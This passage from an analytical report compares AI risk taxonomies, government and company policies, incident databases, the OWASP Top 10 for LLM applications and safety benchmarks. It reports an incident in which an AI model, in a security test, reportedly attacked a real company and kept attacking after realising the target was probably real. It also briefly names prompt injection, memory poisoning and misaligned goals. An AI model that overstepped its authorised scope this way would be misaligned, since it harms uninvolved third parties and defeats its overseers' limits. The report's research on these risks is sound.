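The coders sorted entries into the fraud and false information subdomains partly by cause, which helps explain why the causes within each one match. The definition of fraud begins with "Using AI systems to gain a personal advantage", which already implies a person with a purpose, and 81% of fraud entries are attributed to humans. False information is by definition something AI systems produce inadvertently. The other 19% of fraud entries are more surprising, though many of them may simply not mention a fraudster.

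The sources mostly attribute toxic content to AI systems, but 64% of the entries on it don't make the intent clear. They describe a model that produces hate speech but don't specify whether someone asked for it. A developer would need to know that before choosing between better training data and stricter controls on users.

The entries on power centralisation mostly name humans as the cause but split almost evenly on intent, at 35% and 33%. The subdomain has roughly 50 to 60 entries, so that difference is about one entry. Slattery and colleagues suggest that such splits could mean a risk is contested, authors describe it inconsistently, or it is more complex than others.

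Complexity seems the most likely reason here. The team's description of the subdomain includes governments that deliberately use AI for censorship and oppression. It also includes people who can't benefit from AI because of their language, a paywall or poor internet access, and nobody may have intended to exclude them. One author can warn about the first problem and another about the second without disagreeing. To find real disagreement, a researcher would have to compare entries about the same narrow event, such as a few companies coming to control most computing power, and check whether some authors describe it as a strategy and others as a side effect of high costs.

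The percentages also count entries, not documents, so a few detailed frameworks can dominate the result. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless refer to "a significant minority of documents" when they discuss power centralisation. Counting each document once per subdomain, with "mixed" as a possible classification, would show how many groups of authors take each view. This matters most for multi-agent risks, where the coders marked 28% of entries as intentional and 43% as unintentional, and all of those entries come from five documents.

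## How governments, companies and academics differ in the risks they list

The Repository's coverage figures combine documents from groups with very different jobs. A standards body lists risks to help organisations manage them, while an AI developer may list them to tell customers what they must not do. If these groups list different risks, a figure such as "present in half of documents" depends partly on how many documents each group contributed.

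*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), compares governments and companies using the policies they set. Its taxonomy, AIR 2024, has 314 risk categories and is one of the Repository's 74 documents. Most other taxonomies draw on research literature, but this one draws on eight government policies and 16 company policies, nearly all of which had some legal or contractual force in 2024.

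### How AIR 2024 turns clauses into categories

The government texts are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, and five Chinese documents on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and ethics review. The company texts come from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. Most are acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. Zeng and colleagues grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets, for instance by combining Cohere's three.

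The researchers read every line, listed each risk that a text explicitly mentions, reworded near-matches to share a label, and grouped the results from the bottom up into four levels. They avoided language models because they feared the models might invent content. They report no measure of how often two readers would have agreed.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
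| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

Companies restrict professional advice in different ways. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its downloadable Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, including law, medicine, accounting and finance. It also prohibited misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health and government services.

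Zeng and colleagues split these clauses by subject. Law, medicine and finance appear in both companies' policies, so they became shared level-4 categories. Accounting and government services appear only in Google's, and each got its own category. All five belong to the level-3 category "Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries". That category is grouped with automated decision-making and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems under the level-2 category "Operational Misuses", which is part of the top-level category "System & Operational Risks".

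Sorting policy clauses into categories records the subject of each clause but omits its conditions. OpenAI's rule allowed a customer to offer legal advice as long as a lawyer checked it. Google's rule on false expertise could apply even if nobody received any advice. Two companies can therefore share a category while prohibiting different things.

Zeng and colleagues produced 132 of their 314 categories, or 42%, by combining every prohibited activity with every protected type of data or person. Discrimination accounts for 60 of these. They cover 20 protected characteristics, such as race, caste and pregnancy, which implies three activities for each, so one more characteristic would add three categories. Privacy accounts for the other 72. The 45 level-3 categories are a better basis for comparing organisations, and the researchers mostly use those.

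### Where companies and governments overlapped in 2024

All 13 sets of company policies mention harassment, criminal activity and two privacy categories. Twelve mention child sexual abuse content, sexual content for money, and the celebration of suffering, such as belittling the victims of a violent event. The policies differ more in the details. AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 narrower risks, including bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private information), and no company names more than six.

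The three governments covered similar numbers of level-3 categories. The EU and China each covered 23, and the US covered either 20 or 16 (the paper gives both figures). The paper also reports seven categories common to all three governments but lists ten. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the pattern that governments and companies agree about privacy but much less about several other risks.

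| Level-3 category | Governments whose policies include it | Company sets that mention it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised privacy violations | EU, US, China | 13 |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | EU, US, China | 7 |
| Unsafe autonomous operation of systems | EU, US, China | 6 |
| Unfair market practices | EU, US, China | 2 |
| Disrupting social order | China | 2 |
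| Disempowering workers | US | 0 |

The two sets of company policies that mention unfair market practices and social order belong to DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese. Zeng and colleagues compared these policies with China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, which cover 20 of the level-3 categories. Both companies covered more than 90% of those categories. The exceptions were professional advice and unsafe autonomous operation, for which the companies' disclaimers make users bear the risk. This is fairly good evidence that the companies wrote their policies with the rules in mind, although a stronger test would compare their policies from before and after the rules took effect.

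The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven of the EU's 23 risk categories. Many of the others appear only in its recitals, the non-binding paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The US order was also mostly a statement of policy with instructions to federal agencies. Zeng and colleagues write that it prohibited the disempowerment of workers, but the sentence they quote only states how AI "should not be deployed".

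They conclude that governments regulate fewer risks than companies already prohibit, so governments might be able to add requirements without further burdening some companies. The difference in the number of risks is partly a result of how the researchers chose the documents. They left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because those companies' policies were too general to add new categories, which left only companies with detailed lists. They also pooled twice as many company documents as government ones.

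Complying with a new legal duty may not be cheap for a company, even if its own policy already lists the same risk. For example, forbidding customers to commit fraud commits a company to much less than a legal duty to test whether its model helps fraudsters.

Zeng and colleagues also caution against treating coverage as a score. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the level-3 categories, but this figure measures which risks a company's policy mentions, not what the company does about them. A longer list is also not always better, because Zeng and colleagues consider some categories taken from Chinese texts, such as "subverting state power", to amount to censorship.

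### What has changed since the 2024 snapshot

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. It was the only US government text in AIR 2024, and the only source of any kind for the category on workers. Much US lawmaking on AI has since moved to the states. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous issue, on subjects including deepfakes, the safety of companion chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content, and AI in health insurance. A new count of US categories would have to combine dozens of laws with different scopes, and "the US" might no longer be a useful unit of comparison.

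The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after Zeng and colleagues wrote, and the EU has already amended it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps. Of the companies in AIR 2024, only Stability AI, an image-model developer, had explicitly named non-consensual nudity in its policy.

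The newer texts also cover risks that acceptable use policies rarely address. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025.

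Company policies change even faster. AIR 2024 includes two versions of OpenAI's usage policy, from before and after January 2024. The later version no longer had explicit entries on depicting violence or on military use, but had more on political manipulation. AIR 2024 is still useful as a vocabulary, and researchers have since built a safety benchmark on it, but its comparisons date from mid-2024.

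### Comparing author types in the Repository

The Repository allows a second comparison, because Slattery and colleagues record which of the 24 subdomains each document covers. The figures for six documents by governments and companies are:

| Document | Author | Subdomains covered |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) | IBM | 16 |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) | China's TC260 | 15 |
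| *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) | UK Government Office for Science | 12 |
| Generative AI profile (2024) | NIST, the US standards institute | 10 |
| *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* (2023) | UK science department | 8 |
| *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | Allianz, an insurer | 7 |

The two companies have the highest and lowest figures, with all four government documents between them. Two UK government documents from the same year differ by four subdomains. Allianz wrote its report four years before ChatGPT, so its low figure may reflect its date more than the concerns of insurers. The TC260 figure is for the first version of its framework.

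Three of the four government documents, TC260 and the two from the UK, have entries on AI systems pursuing their own goals in conflict with human ones. The fourth, NIST, has none, and neither does IBM. This is only weak evidence that governments worry about the subject more than companies do, because 49% of all documents in the Repository have such an entry. If each of the four government documents had a 49% chance of including one, at least three would do so about 30% of the time.

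The documents' stated scope explains the split better. NIST's profile covers risks with existing evidence and explicitly leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The UK government published its documents before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They cover "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, and one has "future risks" in its title. NIST's omission of misaligned goals therefore doesn't show that the institute considered them unimportant.

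Slattery and colleagues label all 74 documents by author type, and their table of causes shows whether each document has at least one entry of a given kind. The following counts combine these two sources and add the 12 documents that explicitly define risk.

| Author type | Documents | With a pre-deployment risk | With an intentional risk | That define risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 40 | 25 | 35 | 4 |
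| Company | 15 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 12 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Government | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The other two documents are a paper by a United Nations official and the joint framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. (The marks in the table of causes add up to 44 documents with a pre-deployment risk, so the 59% that Slattery and colleagues print, not their count of 46, appears to be correct.)

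Intentional risks appear in 87% of company documents and 88% of university documents. The two groups differ by nine percentage points on pre-deployment risks, but one document shifts the company figure by almost seven points and the government figure by 20. With so few documents, only a very large difference between groups would be detectable.

Governments stand out only in how often they define their terms. If the 12 definitions were spread randomly across the 74 documents, three or more would fall among the five government documents about 3% of the time. Governments may define terms more often because they need wording that others can apply, but with several comparisons in a small table, one could easily look unusual by chance.

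The groups are less distinct than their labels suggest. Seven of the 15 company documents have a first author at Google or Google DeepMind, and none has one at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft, so the "company" column describes one firm's researchers about as much as the industry. AIR 2024 counts as a company document because its first author works at Virtue AI, although a third of its source texts are government policies.

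Some of the labels are also debatable. Slattery and colleagues list Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, as a non-governmental organisation, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety as a university. They put the 2024 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* under non-governmental organisations and the 2025 edition under universities because the lead author's listed affiliation changed, although the UK science department published the 2025 edition. There are only five government documents, so reclassifying two or three could change any conclusion about governments.

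### What companies and universities study

The research an organisation publishes, like its list of risks, is a sign of what it considers important. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They identified 1,178 of the papers, about 12%, as work on safety and reliability.

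They found that company research increasingly focused on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing, both done before a model's release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. They also found few papers on several risks of deployed systems, including errors in health care and finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

This sample is much larger than the Repository's 15 company documents and includes the developers missing from them. But it covers only published work, and companies have obvious reasons not to publish what they learn from their users' conversations. Strauss and colleagues regard this as a central problem and recommend giving outside researchers access to data on deployed systems. A lack of papers on addictive features could mean that companies don't study them or that they don't publish the findings.

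Companies concentrate on pre-deployment research, while most of the Repository's entries concern post-deployment risks. These results are compatible, but neither can confirm the other, because the two measures use "pre-deployment" differently. Strauss and colleagues classify research by the stage of development it addresses, while the Repository's coders recorded when a risk occurs. For example, a developer who tests an unreleased model to see whether it would help a fraudster is doing pre-deployment research on a post-deployment risk.

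### Which risks laws and policy documents address

For its governance map, the MIT AI Risk Repository team uses the Domain Taxonomy to classify the documents in AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. In an October 2025 pilot, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update covers over 1,000, from a snapshot that the MIT AI Risk Initiative took on 23 March.

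In the current results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these as the subdomains that the most documents cover:

- security vulnerabilities and attacks
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort are among the five least covered subdomains. They were also at the bottom in the pilot, despite the changes between the two versions. Governance failure's high ranking is unreliable, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's older *AI Governance Map* page acknowledges.

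Unfair discrimination is missing from the top five, though 63% of the frameworks in the Repository mention it. Its absence suggests that legislators and framework authors have somewhat different priorities, but it doesn't prove neglect, since discrimination may have come sixth.

Security is at the top of the map, and more than ten of the 13 company sets in AIR 2024 mention each of the three security categories, but the two results concern different dangers. Matching them because they share the word "security" would be an example of the jingle fallacy. The company policies mainly forbid customers to use a model to attack other people's systems. The MIT subdomain covers weaknesses in the AI system itself, while attacks on others belong in MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons.

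The map also includes many texts that are not in force. Most of the documents are what the team calls hard law, meaning texts with legally binding obligations, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of these had been enacted. Another 46% were defunct, meaning they had stopped binding anyone or no longer had any prospect of doing so, and the rest were still proposals. The online charts have a filter for enacted documents, which is better for finding out what the law requires, while the full collection is more useful for studying what American legislators have thought worth writing about.

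In the pilot, public administration, scientific research and national security had the most coverage, while hospitality, the arts and real estate had the least. These results also need to be interpreted cautiously, because the differences may partly reflect whom Congress can most easily direct. Many of the documents are federal, and Congress has more direct control over federal agencies than over private businesses such as hotels.

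The team now interprets its results more cautiously. Its older page suggests that legislators are willing to spend attention and resources on model safety rather than on "human centered risks", and oddly gives AI welfare as an example of the latter. The current page says instead that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is, whether technical or legal tools exist for it, and how closely it matches established regulatory ideas. A systematic check of the language model's classifications is still under way, so small differences between subdomains mean little for now.

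### Why the lists differ

A document's purpose probably explains more of the difference in listed risks than the type of organisation that wrote it. The best evidence comes from organisations with more than one list. DeepSeek's terms for its own platform cover nearly all of AIR 2024's 17 content-safety categories, while the licence for its downloadable model addresses only five of them in detail. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, has a longer list than the terms for its own AI service. Because each pair comes from one company, the company's general attitude to risk can't explain the difference.

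Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, included greater inequality and worse jobs among their risks from language models. Google's use policies cover only two or three of AIR 2024's societal categories, and none of them concerns workers. A research paper can describe what AI might do to the labour market, but a use policy sets rules for individual customers, none of whom causes mass unemployment alone.

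The same reasoning applies to risks from the model itself, since a company has little reason to forbid its customers to let the model develop its own goals. Developers discuss such risks in separate policies on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zeng and colleagues deliberately excluded those policies because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with law, so AIR 2024 is not evidence that companies ignore loss of control.

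The laws that apply to a company also visibly affect which risks it lists. Only the Chinese companies mention disrupting social order, and of the EU, the US and China, only China regulates it. DeepSeek, which had the broadest coverage, was also the only company serving customers in all three. However, only two of the companies are Chinese, and they might share some of their government's concerns without being legally required to.

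Many readers will first suspect that commercial interest explains the differences. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that scores 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. The post attributes this to a structural limit of self-governance, not to bad faith. Only about a dozen of its scores (2%) represent provisions with enforcement, almost all of them in the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

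AIR 2024 offers some support for the view that commercial interests affect which risks companies list. No company policy it examined covered the disempowerment of workers. The purpose of a use policy doesn't explain this gap, because such a policy could easily forbid employers to monitor staff excessively with a model. Companies may have left the category out because employers are valuable customers, or they may not have considered it, since it came from an executive order only a few months old.

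Commercial interest can also make a list longer. IBM publishes its *AI Risk Atlas* in the documentation for watsonx, the platform through which it sells AI and AI governance tools. A company that sells help managing risks has a reason to name many of them, and IBM's list is the broadest of the six compared above. If self-interest could explain either a short list or a long one, a list's length is not evidence of self-interest.

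The last explanation is that reviewers created some of the differences when they chose the documents, so "government" covers different documents in each dataset. Four of the five government documents in the Repository came from expert suggestions. They include two from the UK and none from an EU institution. The Repository also excludes non-English texts, which leaves out most of the world's governments. AIR 2024 covers three jurisdictions and favours detailed company policies, and the governance map consists mostly of American documents.

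These data can show that an organisation's lists vary with their purpose and, less firmly, that company policies follow local law. They can't isolate the effect of commercial interest, because almost every company text in AIR 2024 is a set of rules for customers and most company documents in the Repository are research papers. A better test would hold the purpose constant. Researchers could compare the safety tests that companies and government institutes run on the same model, or survey people from companies, governments and universities, asking them to list the risks of one system under identical instructions. The survey would need far more than five government participants to detect anything but a very large difference.

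## Comparing what frameworks list with what has gone wrong

Researchers use reports of AI systems causing harm to find out which of the listed risks have happened, since comparing the lists with each other can't show this. They code each report with the taxonomies they used for the frameworks, then compare each category's share of incidents with its share of risk entries. A large difference may mean that framework authors have overlooked something, but it may also come from the way people record incidents.

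### Where incident records come from

The AI Incident Database relies mostly on the press. Its editors collect news reports, combine those about the same event into one numbered incident, and accept submissions from anyone. By September 2026, the numbering on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1697. In one recently added incident, an AI note-taking tool caused an Australian patient's medical record to falsely mention illegal drugs.

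In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, counted 148 additions from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. The events can be much older than the additions. In September 2026, for example, the editors added the case of a Kansas police officer who used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, which a local television station had reported in 2022.

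The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also searches the news, but it records hazards separately from incidents. One entry covers official advice to open several bank accounts after a cyberattack on a government department. The attackers had probably used AI. The monitor classifies the entry as a hazard because nobody had reported any loss or disruption to the public's accounts. The AI Incident Database puts harms and near harms in one numbered series, so counts from the two sources aren't interchangeable.

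### How the AI Incident Tracker classifies reports

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses the Repository's two taxonomies to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, reports 1,600 classified incidents. Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT FutureTech, built the original version, and the company Arcola AI now runs the tracker.

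*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to a language model twice. The model first reads the news reports, writes a summary, lists the harms and assigns the causal and domain codes. It then rates the severity of those harms without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because the commentary had led to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can trace a mistake.

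The Domain Taxonomy has no categories for deaths or financial losses, so severity needs a separate scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 types of harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from a scheme by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the team added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. An incident can cause several types of harm, so the totals for each type overlap.

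There is little published evidence on accuracy. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful pilot, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on an answer for each. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those agreed answers.

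The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, measured with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the Causal Taxonomy, every model matched the human consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other. On domains, most models scored about the same as the reviewers, and on subdomains some scored lower than the reviewers by about one incident.

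This standard is more lenient than it sounds, because it compares the models' agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose two reviewers agreed on six of ten incidents and settled the other four by adopting each reviewer's answer for two of them. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matched it on six would equal the "human baseline" but agree with the consensus less often than either reviewer.

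Ten incidents is also a very small sample. Even with a perfect score, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, since (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05. The team acknowledges the small sample and plans a larger study, after which it will reclassify the whole database with a newer model. Until then, differences of a few percentage points between domains mean little.

### The seven domains side by side

The fullest published breakdown of incidents by domain is on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which reports an early automatic classification of 988 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* gives later shares for the two largest domains. Its figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, roughly the size of the database in autumn 2025.

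| Domain | Share of documents | Share of entries | Share of 988 incidents | Later share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% | 22% | – |
| 2. Privacy and security | 67% | 13% | 8% | – |
| 3. Misinformation | 47% | 5% | 11% | – |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% | 29% | 35% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% | 4% with domain 6 | – |
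| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 77% | 19% | 4% with domain 5 | – |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% | 26% | 22% |

The share of entries depends on how finely authors divide a subject, but it is still a better match for the share of incidents than the share of documents is. The tracker assigns each incident to one domain, so the incident shares add up to 100%, as the entry shares do. The document shares can add up to more because one document can cover all seven domains.

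Socioeconomic and environmental harms account for about a fifth of entries but almost no incidents, with no more than three reported in any year according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*. Malicious use accounts for about twice as large a share of incidents as of entries, and it made up 57% of incidents reported in 2025.

The seventh domain appears to match perfectly, at 26% of entries and 26% of incidents, but the subdomains show that this is a coincidence.

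| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries | Incidents (of 988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% | 253 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% | At most 8 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 37% | 5% | 193 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% | 6 |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% | 115 |

Nearly all the incidents in the seventh domain involve systems that don't work well enough, such as a driverless car that fails to detect a cyclist. The rest of the domain, including misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities, makes up about 18% of entries and less than 1% of incidents. Similarly, within malicious use, more frameworks mention cyberattacks and weapons than fraud, but the tracker recorded about 30 times as many incidents of fraud.

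### How the record has changed

Incident reports increased by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article for TIME. Reports of malicious use grew fastest, to eight times their 2022 level. In 2025, reports of misinformation and discrimination fell, while reports in the human-computer interaction domain rose, including cases of users who developed delusions while talking to chatbots.

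According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the shares attributed to humans and to intentional acts. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents.

The share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability fell over the same period, but their number may have risen slightly while fraud grew much faster. The early classification put 261 incidents in the seventh domain, and the later share of 22% corresponds to about 270.

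Any comparison between frameworks and incidents therefore depends on when it is made. An author who studied the incidents of 2021 would have had good reason to emphasise unreliable systems over scams.

### What a mismatch can and can't show

Incident counts depend heavily on what journalists find worth reporting. Atherton told Booth that the press covers only some incidents, that people submit only some of those to the database, and that part of the increase reflects greater media interest in AI. A deepfake scam with a named victim is easy to report, but a job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved. There could therefore be many more cases of discrimination than the 115 recorded.

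Some harms have no single event to report. If a thousand companies each hire slightly fewer translators because of AI, the result may be serious unemployment without any incident to record. The Initiative says that its severity scale can't capture diffuse harms such as lost jobs, because it rates incidents one at a time. Competition between developers, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and lack of transparency aren't single events either. Together they make up about 13% of entries, and an incident database would normally record their consequences under other headings.

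The probability of rare catastrophes is hard to estimate from past incidents. By the same calculation as for the pilot, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with an annual probability as high as 26%, even if the probability had stayed constant. It probably hasn't, because AI systems can now do things they couldn't do a few years ago. One AI Incident Database entry from July 2026 describes a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company whose domain name matched that of a fictional target, and kept attacking after recognising that the target was probably real. Nobody could have estimated the frequency of such events from the 988 earlier incidents. Counts also give a minor error and a disaster equal weight, so a comparison of priorities would need evidence on severity, such as expert forecasts.

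Given these objections, the mismatch over socioeconomic harms is only weak evidence that framework authors give the subject too much attention. We would expect few recorded incidents whether AI was causing widespread unemployment or none at all. Employment and wage statistics would be much better evidence.

The mismatch over fraud remains, at least in a limited form. By the later count, the tracker had recorded 329 incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, about 27% of all incidents, yet 63% of the frameworks have no entry in that subdomain. Missing reports of other harms are a reason to add those harms to a framework, but they don't justify leaving fraud out. Press bias could exaggerate fraud's share, but hundreds of documented cases are enough to include it in any general list of present-day risks.

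Newer frameworks haven't obviously corrected the omission. In Slattery and colleagues' coverage table, only three of the 11 frameworks dated 2025 have an entry on fraud. Some of the other eight cover narrow subjects, such as robots or interacting agents, which makes the omission more understandable. The 2024 US list of generative AI risks has no entry on fraud either, although the table places each entry in only one category, so a related item may appear elsewhere. These gaps don't show that fraud should receive 27% of attention or budgets.

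### A test of the OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit known for its guidance on software security, publishes a list, ranked by experts, of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), written by two leaders of that project, compares the experts' ranking with one based on incidents. A ranked list allows a sharper test than the Repository does because it shows which risks the experts consider most important.

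About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson also collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had usable labels. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every record to one of the 20 risks or marked it as out of scope. A human reviewer then decided the correct label for 1,200 records, and the researchers used these to estimate how often the automatic labels were wrong and adjust the counts.

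The two rankings barely agreed. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. Only 17 of the 20 risks had enough data for the comparison. The five largest disagreements were:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting harmful content in an agent's memory) | 4 | 16 |
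| Exploiting the interface between a model and its tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Using a language model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers actively defend against prompt injection, and that few attacks therefore succeed and reach the public record. If so, a low count may be a result of the experts' attention rather than a reason to reduce it. The attacks on memory and tools are new, and public records may not yet reflect them.

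Misinformation ranks high partly because it is hard to separate from other categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a weaponised use of AI, and possibly also a way past safety filters that check only text. The language models and the human reviewer both struggled to separate those three categories. The models also confused exposing a system's hidden instructions with overriding them, since attackers often do one in order to do the other. The models did worst on weaknesses in databases that store text as numerical vectors, which they confused with data poisoning. Only 13% of the records they put in the vector database category belonged there, compared with 93% for prompt injection.

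A more basic limitation is that about 95% of the records come from public databases of software vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability may never have harmed anyone. Under the OECD's definitions, many of these "incidents" would be hazards at most. The other 342 records come from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies. A ranking based on this sample partly reflects which flaws security researchers look for and publish.

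Lambros and Wilson call the experts' ranking "robust" because no alternative classifier changed the result. But their test checked whether other language models would rank the incidents differently, so it supports the incident ranking but does not show whether the experts were right. Three of the four alternatives also appear to be the same models that originally labelled the records. The paper is also inconsistent about out-of-scope records. It reports that the models marked 2,394 records as out of scope, but later states that the classifier behind the ranking never used that label.

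For the final 2026 list, OWASP weighted the experts' votes at 75% and the incident data at 25%. Those weights were a matter of judgement, though a low weight for the incidents seems sensible given the quality of the labels. Prompt injection stayed near the top, and misinformation stayed in the lower half.

### Counting incidents and coding their causes

Databases also differ in what they count, so better classifiers wouldn't solve every problem in these comparisons. They treat near misses differently, and Sidhu and colleagues point out in their July 2026 review of incident governance that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins. An editor might record one incident if a gang uses one deepfake to defraud a thousand people, but a thousand incidents if a thousand criminals defraud one person each. Fraud's share of incidents could therefore change a good deal while the number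 of victims stayed the same.

Causal codes are also hard to compare. In the early classification, the tracker attributed 71% of incidents to AI and 28% to humans, while the Repository's coders attributed 42% of risk entries to AI and 38% to humans. The tracker placed only 2% of incidents before deployment, compared with 13% of the Repository's entries. That gap is weak evidence about when faults begin, because a fault usually has to reach users before anyone reports harm from it.

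The most suspicious difference is that the Repository's coders chose "Other" for 20% to 30% of entries on each factor, while the language model chose it for about 1% of incidents. News reports contain more detail than one-line risk entries, which may explain part of the difference. But early reports often leave the cause unclear, and the model may have been biased toward definite answers. The pilot doesn't rule this out, because its reviewers followed the same instructions as the model and may have had the same bias.

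Sidhu and colleagues describe several ways to record causes with less false precision. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme in the AI Incident Database marks each label as "known" or "potential". The European Commission's template for serious incidents requires only a likely cause at first and the root cause in a final report. The OECD's reporting framework distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

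The OECD approach would suit the Australian medical record. The note-taking tool invented the claim about drugs, but if the doctor saved the note without checking it, overreliance on the tool was also a cause. The MIT codes would record only one of these causes, or neither. The tracker team is considering scoring the relevance of every domain instead of choosing one, and the same change would help with causes.

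## Checking which risks safety benchmarks test

Incident databases cover harms that have already happened. Developers also look for problems before release, partly with safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare how models behave in situations that could lead to harm. An item is usually a prompt, such as a request for help with fraud, and the score is often the share of such requests that a model refuses.

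Researchers audit benchmarks much as the MIT team coded risk entries. They assign every item to a category in a taxonomy, count the items in each category and note which categories are empty. The result depends on the benchmarks and taxonomy they choose, so an empty category doesn't always mean that nobody tests for the risk.

### AIR-Bench 2024

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the 314 categories of AIR 2024 into a benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024*. They first audited three existing benchmarks against the taxonomy's 45 level-3 categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, discrimination against protected groups or "disrupting social order". Of the three governments in AIR 2024, only China regulates the last of these, so some benchmark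 authors may not have wanted to test it.

To write the new prompts, the team had language models draft requests for each of the 314 categories. Experts edited each prompt, typically two or three times, until every category had five to ten good ones. GPT-4o then rewrote these in uncommon dialects, and also with claims that some authority endorsed the request. Experts revised the results. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. In one prompt, a bank's AI assistant receives a fictional customer's income, debts and credit score and has to decide whether he can borrow $50,000.

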